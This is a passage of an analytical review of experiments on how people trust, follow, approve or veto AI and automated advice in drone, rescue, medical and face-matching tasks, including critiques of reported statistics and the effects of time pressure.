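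The gap between human and AI advisers can also be much smaller than in Zurich. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed or defied advice to act selfishly or prosocially. When the decision-maker followed prosocial advice, human advisers received an average responsibility score of 37.5 and AI advisers 35.0. The type of adviser explained less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. When the decision-maker defied prosocial advice, the scores for human and AI advisers did not differ significantly.

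### Did participants follow the AI more often?

Participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human expert's in only two of the four decisions, although the opening summary of *Capable but Amoral?* reports this result without that limit. The table gives the share of participants who chose something other than what the adviser proposed.

| | Human expert | AI | Reported p-value |
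|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 50% | 52% | 0.558 |
| Second decision | 49% | 55% | 0.454 |
| Third decision | 46% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fourth decision | 43% | 38% | below 0.001 |
| Average | 47% | 46% | |

Over all four decisions, participants departed from the human's advice 47% of the time and from the AI's 46% of the time. These rates show no sign of the algorithm aversion that the researchers had predicted, and very little sign of a general preference for the AI. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, similarly finds that neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation adequately describes how people respond to AI.

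The case for the AI depends on the change between the second and third decisions, when departures from its advice fell by 16 percentage points and departures from the human's advice fell by only three. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants came to rely more on both advisers because neither had made a grave mistake. This is plausible, but gradual learning would probably produce a steadier decline than the one for the AI, whose advice participants departed from in 52, 55, 39 and 38% of cases.

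Some of the p-values cannot be right. The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the answers of people who followed one adviser and rejected the other. For the second decision, the difference between 49% and 55% would give a p-value of at most about 0.3, whatever the individual answers were, but the reported value is 0.454. The researchers also report that reliance on the AI rose significantly between the third and fourth decisions, with p below 0.001. The share of people departing from its advice fell from 39% to 38%. Even allowing for rounding, that is a net change of at most eight people, which could not give a p-value below about 0.008.

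The result for the fourth decision is possible but strange. A difference between 43% and 38% can be that significant only if around nine in ten participants either followed both advisers or rejected both. That much agreement would be surprising if the type of advice came in an independently random order for each adviser, because a participant who always used the probability rule, for instance, would often follow one adviser's fourth recommendation and reject the other's.

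This matters because the order of the advice could make reliance appear to change. If recommendations based on the more popular rule came later, people would follow more of the later advice without trusting the adviser more. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that they randomised the order of the advice types, which should prevent this. They do not say whether they also randomised the order of the dilemmas, and some dilemmas may have made the recommended option more attractive. They put their cleaned data in a public repository, and a reanalysis should begin by checking which types of advice and which dilemmas appeared at each of the four positions.

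### Agreement without reliance

Each adviser split its recommendations evenly between the two rules, so a participant who ignored the adviser and always applied the same rule would have gone against the advice 50% of the time. The actual averages, 47% and 46%, were close to that.

The figures are therefore compatible with very different amounts of reliance. The departure rate would be 47% if 6% of participants followed every recommendation and everyone else ignored the adviser and applied one rule. It would also be about 47% if 30% followed every recommendation and the rest picked one of the three locations at random. A group with no adviser would have shown how often people choose each location on their own, without requiring anyone to answer twice in 30 seconds.

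The two advisers can still be compared, because people who ignore advice do so in both cases, but these people reduce the average difference between them. If a fifth of participants paid attention to the adviser and followed the AI 20 percentage points more often than the human, the difference in the whole sample would be only four points. Similar averages for the two advisers could mean that people valued their advice equally, or that most people were too busy comparing the locations to care who was advising them.

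The eight decisions also partly reveal each participant's own rule. Someone who always goes to the likeliest rescue, whatever the adviser recommends, is probably using the probability rule. A reanalysis could focus on recommendations that went against a person's usual rule, since those are the cases in which following the advice suggests that it changed the decision.

### Did the human's role matter?

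In a later summary of the experiment, Christen and colleagues write that participants "equally trusted the recommendation and vetoed the decision made by others." The evidence that trust was equal under operational and supervisory control is fairly good. The reported statistics imply that average trust in the AI differed by about 0.15 points, and a true difference of more than 0.4 points would be surprising. The difference in trust in the human expert was smaller.

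The evidence about vetoes is much weaker. Tolmeijer and colleagues used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether the role affected reliance. The coefficient for the role was 0.369 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.766, p = 0.068), which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.45 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.15).

Suppose that 50% of people in one role had the outcome the regression counted as a "yes". An odds ratio of 1.45 would put the figure in the other role at 59%, with an interval from 49% to 68%. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of 18 percentage points, which would matter to an organisation choosing between the two roles.

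The researchers do not state whether a "yes" in the regression means switching away from the expert's proposal or following it, and they do not say which role had the higher code. The coefficient could therefore mean that supervisors were more likely to let the expert's choice stand, or more likely to reject it.

The experiment could have given a more precise answer. Its 428 participants made eight decisions each, for a total of 3,424. If these decisions were all independent, the standard error of the coefficient would be about 0.07. Decisions by the same person are related, so the correct figure would be higher. But the reported standard error is 0.202, roughly what one would expect from a single yes-or-no outcome per person. With an error that large, a difference had to be at least about 14 percentage points, such as 50% against 64%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

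Another difficulty is that the study excluded the 47 people who missed a deadline, about a tenth of those who had completed the training. If each missed just one of eight decisions, adding the missed decisions back would hardly change the overall rates. But the exclusion removes the people who had the most trouble with the time limit, and whether the drone stays put or leaves for the adviser's location if they run out of time would matter most for them.

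Even the number of excluded people is uncertain. The analyses of how the role affected trust and responsibility divided participants into eight groups, by role, story and order of advisers. Their 461 degrees of freedom imply 469 participants, as does the comparison of how responsible people felt with each adviser. It seems that 41 of the 47 people were included in some analyses and excluded from others.

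The comparisons between the human and AI advisers contain a similar slip. The researchers describe the tests of responsibility as paired, which would be correct because the same people rated both advisers. But the degrees of freedom for these tests, and for the comparisons of trust, are those of tests that treat the ratings as coming from two separate groups. This usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the gaps in capacity trust and responsibility would probably be even clearer in a correct analysis.

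The role did have one significant effect, on how responsible participants held the programmer. But the averages were 3.69 under operational control and 3.7 under supervisory control. A difference of 0.01 cannot be significant in a sample this size, so either an average is misprinted or the test measured something else. The researchers also found that the effect of the role depended on the story and on which adviser came first. They tested the role and its combinations with the other two factors on six responsibility ratings, so about one significant result would be expected by chance. All three significant results concern the programmer, and the researchers suggest further research before drawing conclusions.

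Because they found no effect, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about the exact form of human control and more about how AI can improve ethical decisions, provided that a human remains responsible. That goes too far, because both groups saw a preset answer and were told they were responsible, and the people who ran out of time dropped out. The researchers partly agree. They call their change in autonomy subtle and expect that removing the human altogether could have a substantial effect.

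### Trained operators and other settings

The participants were members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that lay people tend to prefer algorithmic advice more than experts do. They planned a comparison with experts. A rescue officer might trust the AI less, or might recognise the numbers as the kind of estimate that is often wrong. The researchers defend their choice of participants by arguing that governments will need public support before they use such systems. That is a good reason to study what the public thinks of AI advisers, but students' behaviour is still a poor guide to how trained operators use them.

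A further limitation is that the advice in the experiment never failed, whereas real operators would see some of it fail. The researchers deliberately kept its quality constant so that they could separate people's general attitude to AI from their reaction to its performance. Schenk and Vörös report that Bernstein said at the Swiss workshop that first impressions strongly influence how people judge an AI, and that confidence lost early takes a long time to regain. If so, a single bad recommendation in the first mission might have removed the AI's lead in capacity trust.

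A later study by one of the Zurich researchers examined trust when people have reason to think the AI and human advisers are equally good. In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer and Loi (2025) report experiments with 1,276 participants across five areas in which people use AI. They argue that the best test of whether someone trusts an AI too much or too little is to compare that trust with their trust in a human expert who has the same relevant abilities. About half of the participants trusted the two equally, but the proportion varied considerably between areas, so the Zurich scores may not apply to other uses of AI advice, let alone to other emergencies.

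The Zurich participants could see that both advisers made reasonable proposals, but they didn't know how often either had been right before. Some may have given the AI a higher capacity score because they assumed that software calculates better than a person under pressure, which is a sensible assumption when the task involves multiplying 87 by 0.51 in a few seconds.

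## Approving, vetoing and adjusting: experiments that changed the human role

The human's role had no significant effect on trust or reliance in the Zurich experiment, but the two roles were very similar. In both, participants saw a preset choice and could change it. Other experiments varied the role much more, from doing the whole task by hand to correcting a machine after it had acted.

### Four drones and four arrangements

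Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, gave each participant four simulated drones that were searching a desert town for soldiers. The drones flew themselves and photographed the soldiers they detected. Each soldier then had to go on the map as an enemy, a friend or neither. At the end of the five-minute mission, the participant chose the route with no enemies for a supply convoy. Every participant flew four missions, one under each of these arrangements:

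- Manual: the participant classifies each soldier without help.
- Advice: a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" appears, and the participant selects a category and confirms it.
- Consent: the drone has already selected a category, and the participant confirms or changes it.
- Veto: the drone selects and confirms the category itself, and the participant can change it afterwards.

Advice and consent are forms of operational control. Veto is closer to supervisory control, but there was no countdown during which participants could block the drone's classification. It went on the map at once, and they could only correct it later. In all four arrangements, participants chose the convoy's route, so a wrong label did no harm before they made that choice.

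The analysis covered 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. The researchers told them the drones would be right about 90% of the time. In each mission, the drones missed two targets. They also mislabelled two others in the advice, consent and veto conditions.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
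| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under manual and advice, and reported less workload and stress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures, nor did manual and advice.

The improvement was only about one target per mission. If the percentages refer to all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored 85%, because the drones labelled 22 targets correctly on their own. Participants under veto averaged the equivalent of 23 targets.

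Under veto, participants corrected the fewest mislabelled targets and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that the middle arrangements, advice and consent, keep people better informed, and they cite the convoy routes as further evidence. The routes are weak evidence, because two participants chose a wrong route under veto and none did under advice, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven half the time. Rebensky and colleagues report no statistical test for the corrections.

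### Why trust did not differ

After each mission, participants rated their trust in the drones on a ten-point scale. The ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements (p = 0.262). The researchers also counted how often participants took photographs themselves, treating this as a sign of distrust. Participants did this most under advice, followed by consent. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.039), but a combined test of ratings and photographs just missed significance (p = 0.06).

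Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the wording of the messages had an effect. The advice messages used the wording that a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while the consent messages used "marked", which may raise fewer doubts. But participants took photographs when they believed a drone had missed a target, and doubting a label is no reason to take one. The amount of work also changed along with the wording, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

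Another suggestion is that trust stayed similar because the drones never explained their classifications. Explanations were missing from all four arrangements, so their absence could explain why trust was low in every one, but not why the human's role made no difference. The researchers also cite a study in which automated cars that gave more explanations did not receive higher trust ratings.

They also suggest that participants became complacent under veto, which would explain the uncorrected mistakes. However, complacent participants should have trusted the drones noticeably more, and their trust ratings rose only slightly. The screen layout may be enough to explain the mistakes, because under veto the classified targets went straight to a tab labelled "solved", and participants had to go there to look for errors.

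A simpler explanation for the trust ratings is that the drones were about 92% reliable at every task in every arrangement, and participants knew roughly what to expect. If people base their trust mainly on how often a machine is right, participants had no reason to change their ratings. They did have preferences about their role. They rated consent as the most effective arrangement (4.1 out of 5) and advice as the least (3.3), and one wrote about veto, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me".

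The study could also have missed a real difference. To reach significance, the arrangements had to account for about 6% of the variation within participants' trust ratings, and they accounted for about 3%. The researchers had also removed six people because their trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average. This was risky because if veto had made a few people distrust the drones intensely, removing them could have hidden the effect.

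The human's role may matter more when a machine acts against the person's wishes. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had 324 people use a simulated smart home that sometimes acted against their wishes, for example by turning off a light they had just turned on. These conflicts reduced trust more when the home was more automated. Rebensky's drones made mistakes but never undid anything a participant had done. An operator whose veto arrives too late might react in the same way as the smart home users, although using a smart home is very different from carrying out a rescue.

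The comparison between consent and veto comes closest to isolating the effect of the human's role, because the drone chose the category in both and the workload scores were similar, but the targets appeared in different places on the screen. In the other comparisons, participants also had different amounts of help or work, so the better performance under consent and veto cannot be attributed to the role alone.

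### Earlier work on consent and exception

Researchers were already comparing approval with vetoes in the early 2000s. They called approval "management by consent" and vetoing "management by exception".

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review this early work in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They report that Ruff and colleagues found management by consent superior for controlling up to four drones, as it gave operators the best awareness of the situation, the best performance and the most trust. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell write that consent produced the best awareness and performance in Ruff and colleagues' first study, but that a follow-up found no difference. Rebensky's trust ratings conflict with the 2007 review's account, but her similar performance scores for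 consent and veto fit the follow-up.

Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. In the most automated of the four arrangements tested, the software armed and fired the weapons, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Operators in this arrangement showed signs of automation bias, but their workload changed along with their role because they no longer had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. Twelve people are also very few for comparing four arrangements.

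Requiring approval does not reliably prevent the problem. The 2007 review describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators accepted or rejected the drones' plans. Operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

The review also discusses the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues present the shootdowns as automation bias, but add that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training. The term implies that the operators could have recognised the error in 15 seconds, which these problems make doubtful.

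In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied recommendations for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. In a paper-based test, 64 students chose which missile to send to a new target, once with a computer's ranking of the options and once without it. The ranking made them faster but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. Students made more mistakes when the computer's recommendation was wrong because it left out relevant intelligence. However, these students also had more information to consider, which could have made the task harder even without the bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain left the recommendations out of their next prototype. The students always made the final choice, so the experiment does not compare approval with vetoes.

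### The right to adjust a recommendation

Participants in Rebensky's experiment could always overrule the drones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, examined what happens when people have no such right. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, saw nine facts about each of a series of American school students, such as favourite subject and family background. They then predicted each student's percentile in a maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who did worse.

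Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and for any student the two recommendations differed by at most two percentiles. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could change it before submitting.

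Participants who had to hand over the decision chose the algorithm over another person 66% of the time. Allowing participants to adjust the recommendation raised this share by 7 percentage points. They could not choose to rely on their own judgement alone, so the experiment does not show whether they preferred the algorithm to themselves. It also measured whose advice people chose, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

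The right to adjust made the answers slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles for people who handed over the decision and 18.0 for people who could change it (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, by about 11 percentiles on average, but they did not change the right ones:

| | Smaller errors | Largest quarter of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations changed | 64% | 60% |
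| Average size of the change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

A better explanation for this than carelessness is that participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A recommendation is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than similar students, and the profile may contain no sign of this. Suppose the model predicts the 50th percentile for a student who reached the 85th. The profile looks ordinary to the participant, and 50 seems reasonable. A participant who changes the prediction anyway may easily lower it.

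Changing recommendations without knowing where the errors are increases the average error, because it makes good recommendations worse about as often as it improves bad ones. If participants' changes had been unrelated to the errors, and the errors roughly followed a bell curve, the average error would have risen to nearly 19 percentiles. It rose only to 18.0, so the changes probably reflected some useful judgement, but too little to offset the harm they did.

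Sele and Chugunova also found that when participants changed a recommendation, they changed the algorithm's by slightly less than the human's. They call this automation bias, but it is better described as a mild preference for the algorithm, because a participant who could not tell that a recommendation was wrong was not ignoring a warning.

This experiment isolates the effect of the right to adjust better than the drone studies isolate the effect of the human role. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, which saw the same profiles and received nearly identical advice. But the experiment compared operational control with no control at all, so the results do not show how people would use a veto.

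Participants also faced no tight deadlines, and no lives were at stake. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and they never learned during the experiment whether they had been right. In a real emergency, an operator may know something that the software does not, as in the kindergarten example, and the right to adjust could then save lives. But Sele and Chugunova point out that software may also use more information than a person can take in.

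### Can a supervisor know when to intervene?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, states that people need authority, skills, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation in order to intervene. The intervention must also be available and address the risk. Sele and Chugunova's participants had the authority to change recommendations and were very willing to use it, but they had no way to tell which recommendations were bad.

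A supervisor watching a machine at work might have better clues. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this with the lunar lander game that Christen and colleagues cite in their case for letting an AI check the human. The 119 students who took part first tried to land the spacecraft 30 times each and succeeded in about one attempt in ten. They then watched between half and three quarters of each of 40 recorded attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and earned money for correctly predicting whether each would succeed. The AI and the human each landed safely 60% of the time.

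The table shows the share of correct predictions. Some participants knew who was flying and others did not.

| | AI landings | Human landings |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failures, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Participants were worse at predicting the AI in every case, and knowing who was flying made no significant difference. This seems to be because the AI flew in an unfamiliar way. People usually steadied the spacecraft above the landing pad and then descended, whereas the AI tended to come down outside the pad and slide across the ground to it. An AI landing that was going well could therefore look like a failure.

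Someone who always predicted success would have been right 60% of the time. Participants were right about 58 or 59% of the time for the AI's landings, so watching the flight did not help them do better than that. But a supervisor who always expects success never intervenes, so accuracy is not the best measure of a supervisor's usefulness.

Suppose instead that supervisors stop every landing they expect to fail. At the rates for participants who knew the pilot, a supervisor watching 100 AI landings would stop 22 of the 40 that would have failed and 23 of the 60 that would have succeeded. With a human pilot, those numbers would be 26 and 18.

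The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI failed in only five of 100 landings, a supervisor who judged each landing as before would stop about three of the failures and 36 landings that would have succeeded. In practice, people would probably intervene less often once they learned how rare failures were, but they would also miss more of the failures.

Participants gave similar estimates of how many predictions they had got right for the AI and for the human. Supervisors might therefore give a falsely reassuring answer if their organisation asked them whether an AI was harder to oversee than a person.

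Participants who had landed more often themselves did not make more accurate predictions either, though they were more confident in them. This suggests that teaching supervisors to do a task by hand may not be enough to make them good at overseeing a machine that does it differently. But the evidence is limited because few participants became good at the game, and the researchers did not train some people more than others.

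Kandul and colleagues did not vary the human's role, and their participants could not stop a landing. A real supervisor could wait for a clearer view but would then have less time to act. The participants also received no feedback on their predictions, whereas supervisors who learned the outcome of each landing might get better at interpreting the AI's style.

### Restricting the available interventions

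If people cannot tell which interventions will help, a designer might remove the bad ones from the screen. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility.

In one experiment, 274 people recruited online watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery, and a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest.

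The action that would save the drone was available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions. Those with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about what was happening.

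Nobody could have prevented the final crash, but participants with several options still felt more responsible for it, presumably because they thought they had picked the wrong one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", which appear to give the overseer control but cannot prevent harm. The tenth situation in their own study offered such a choice, and the responses suggest that people can feel responsible after making one.

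The groups also had different experiences before the crash. Participants with only one available action had seen the drone saved almost every time, because that action was always right. Those with more options had sometimes chosen badly. The tenth crash was a surprising AI failure for the first group, but the others could see it as another mistake of their own. This may explain part of the difference in how responsible participants felt.

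It is unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The opening summary of *Don't blame me* reports no change in how responsible they held the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Participants held the AI's developer about equally responsible in all four groups. Other features of a task may also affect how responsible people feel. In a medical triage simulation with three team designs, which Bhattacharyya and Carroll (2022) summarise in *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, people seemed to feel less responsible when outcomes took longer to appear.

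Restricting participants to one action made their decisions faster and more accurate, but the gain in accuracy was built into the design because the remaining action was correct. Reducing the options from six to two brought no significant improvement. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper about the same experiment, reports that the researchers left available the wrong actions that people in a previous study had chosen most often. This probably explains the lack of improvement, since greying out actions that hardly anyone would have chosen prevents few mistakes. An AI that removed the most tempting wrong actions might have helped more.

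The 2024 paper also reports that participants with only one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that these effects grew over the ten situations. Among participants with more options, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Autonomy may have improved their performance, but doing well may also have made them feel more in control.

All four groups worked under a form of operational control, because the participant had to select an action. The experiment varied the number of options, which also changed how difficult the task was and how often participants succeeded, but it did not test a veto. Participants with one action could only approve the AI's proposal or reject everything, and they rejected everything in about 3% of decisions. Because accuracy improved only when participants had no meaningful choice left, Faas and colleagues question whether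 the law should require a human overseer in such cases.

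## What a shorter deadline does to reliance on advice

Everyone in the Zurich drone experiment had 30 seconds per decision, so the results cannot show how participants would have behaved with 10 seconds or two minutes. Most rescue and military experiments have the same limitation. Comparing experiments does not solve it, because a study with a 7-second limit also has a different task, adviser and participants. To find out what time pressure causes, researchers have to change the time limit and keep everything else the same. Most who have done this studied other tasks, such as matching faces or examining tissue samples.

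### When following more advice is the right response

In a simple model, people should follow advice when it is more likely to be right than their own judgement in the time available. Suppose an operator choosing between two options is right 80% of the time with 30 seconds to decide and 60% of the time with 7 seconds. The adviser is right 70% of the time, and the operator cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. The operator then does best by ignoring the advice when given 30 seconds and always following it when given 7.

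An operator who does this is right to follow the advice under the shorter deadline, because it gives 70 right decisions in 100 instead of 60. The change will still look like severe automation bias. The adviser is wrong in 30 of every 100 decisions, and if the two make their mistakes independently, the operator ends up with the adviser's wrong answer 6 times with 30 seconds and 30 times with 7. This increase isn't automation bias, because the operator had no time to spot the adviser's mistakes.

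A shorter deadline also leads to more disagreements. In the example, the operator and adviser disagree on 38 of 100 decisions with a 30-second deadline and on 46 with a 7-second deadline, because the operator makes more mistakes. An operator who switched to the adviser's answer in half of the disagreements would change 19 answers with 30 seconds and 23 with 7 seconds. The switching rate would rise even though the operator was no more willing to defer.

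Real operators find some decisions easier than others, so they can do better than either policy by following the adviser only when they are unsure. The model also applies only to decisions that have a right answer. In the gas scenario, an operator who prefers the probability rule has no reason to adopt an adviser's preference for expected lives saved just because time is short. But the deadline might affect which rule the operator uses, because finding the most expected lives saved takes three multiplications, while the highest percentage can be read off the screen. An operator who wanted to save the most lives on average but could not finish the arithmetic might use the probability rule instead, or trust the adviser's calculation.

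### What happened when researchers shortened the time

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the figures needed for the model. In its second experiment, 316 people recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that covered the most symptoms. The best medicine scored one point, an adequate but inferior one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations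 scored 0.7 points on average.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without timers. One timer counted down the 20-minute session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per patient. Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation at the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
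| Average score, AI advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Average score, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Bad advice followed, AI advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Bad advice followed, own answer first | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes wrong and inferior medicines. When the AI's advice came first, participants with timers followed significantly more of it. They also had a much better reason to follow the AI, which scored 19 points higher than unaided participants with timers but only 4 points higher than those without. Time pressure lowered scores by 15 points among participants without AI, but by only 3 among those who saw its advice first.

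Under time pressure, participants who answered before seeing the advice followed bad advice less often and scored about the same, but they took 55 seconds per patient instead of 41. Whether this approach is better depends on how much a 14-second delay matters. Some of the bad advice was reasonable to accept, since a hurried doctor who sees that a medicine will work may sensibly stop looking for a better one.

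The timers did not force anyone to answer. Participants who saw the advice first finished well within the recommended minute on average, so the experiment shows the effect of haste more than that of a strict deadline. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same participants and found no significant increase in following bad advice with the timers on. People who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after the timers disappeared. Experiments in which everyone faces both short and long limits may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure.

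### More disagreements or more deference

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) shows why a higher switching rate need not mean much more deference. The 129 participants saw pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer from simulated face-recognition software and could change their own. The researchers had told them truthfully that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

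| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The figures for first answers are calculated from the researchers' reported averages. Participants changed significantly more decisions at the shortest limit, 2 seconds, than at the longest, 10 seconds, but their first answers were also worse, so they disagreed with the software more often. If their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they disagreed with it on about 39% of pairs at 2 seconds and 35% at 10. They would then have changed their answers in about 45% of disagreements at 2 seconds and 42% at 10, and more than half of the increase in changed decisions would come from the extra disagreements.

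The software was far more accurate than the participants at every viewing time, so according to the model, they should always have followed it. Doing so would have made them right 92.3% of the time, but their average final score stayed below 80%. Under time pressure, they relied on the software slightly more, but still too little.

It is less clear whether they also accepted more of its mistakes. When the software was wrong, its answer reduced participants' accuracy, relative to their first answers, by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing time and 31% with 10. The difference between the two viewing times was not significant, but the software made only two mistakes at each, which is too few for a good test.

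### Experts and soldiers

Trained people might handle a short deadline better than novices. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) point out in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that experts often have rules of thumb that work well when time is short, so the effect of time pressure depends on expertise.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The study used a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

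Without AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, which was not a significant change. The experts also gave the AI more weight under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Some increase was justified, since their own estimates were worse under the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

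The researchers also counted how often an expert was first right about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, a threshold for a type of genetic test, but wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The rate of 7% understates the risk from wrong estimates, because the 280 include assessments in which the AI was right. But some experts might have crossed the threshold anyway when they saw the same image again weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

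In these cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The military evidence is weaker. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. In some missions an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong, while in others it would kill enemies but might also harm civilians.

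The participants attacked in 96% of the clear attack missions, 2% of the clear no-attack missions and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers expected the 4-second limit to increase reliance on the AI, but they report no significant effect of the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked. Reliance may still have changed. If the AI recommended attacking as often as holding back, participants could have followed it much more closely without attacking more often overall. Testing the prediction requires knowing how often participants followed right or wrong advice, which the researchers do not report.

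Salatino and colleagues found that participants felt slightly less responsible with a 4-second deadline than with a 15-second one. The average fell from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. They see this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, but the averages include missions without any AI. People may feel less responsible for a rushed decision whether or not anyone advised them.

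A task that resembles drone supervision gives clearer evidence that a shorter deadline does harm. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Under the model, however, this counts as a bias only if they had enough time to notice the errors they missed.

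### Why a short deadline changes reliance

People may follow more advice under time pressure because they check less of the evidence. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants searched medical X-rays less when they were short of time and had an automated aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the decline came from missed targets rather than false alarms, which would be expected if people stopped searching too early. In Hua's own experiment, the faces disappeared before the software's answer arrived, so participants could not look at them again. Participants had unlimited time to respond but changed more answers after a shorter look, so having less evidence can increase reliance even when people are not rushed to answer.

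Extra time does not guarantee more checking. In an article for the University of Chicago, Fu reports that Jiayin Zhi gave people 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. With 10 minutes, people who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late or not at all, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. People with early access went back to the documents less while writing, and they added few arguments of their own when they had more time.

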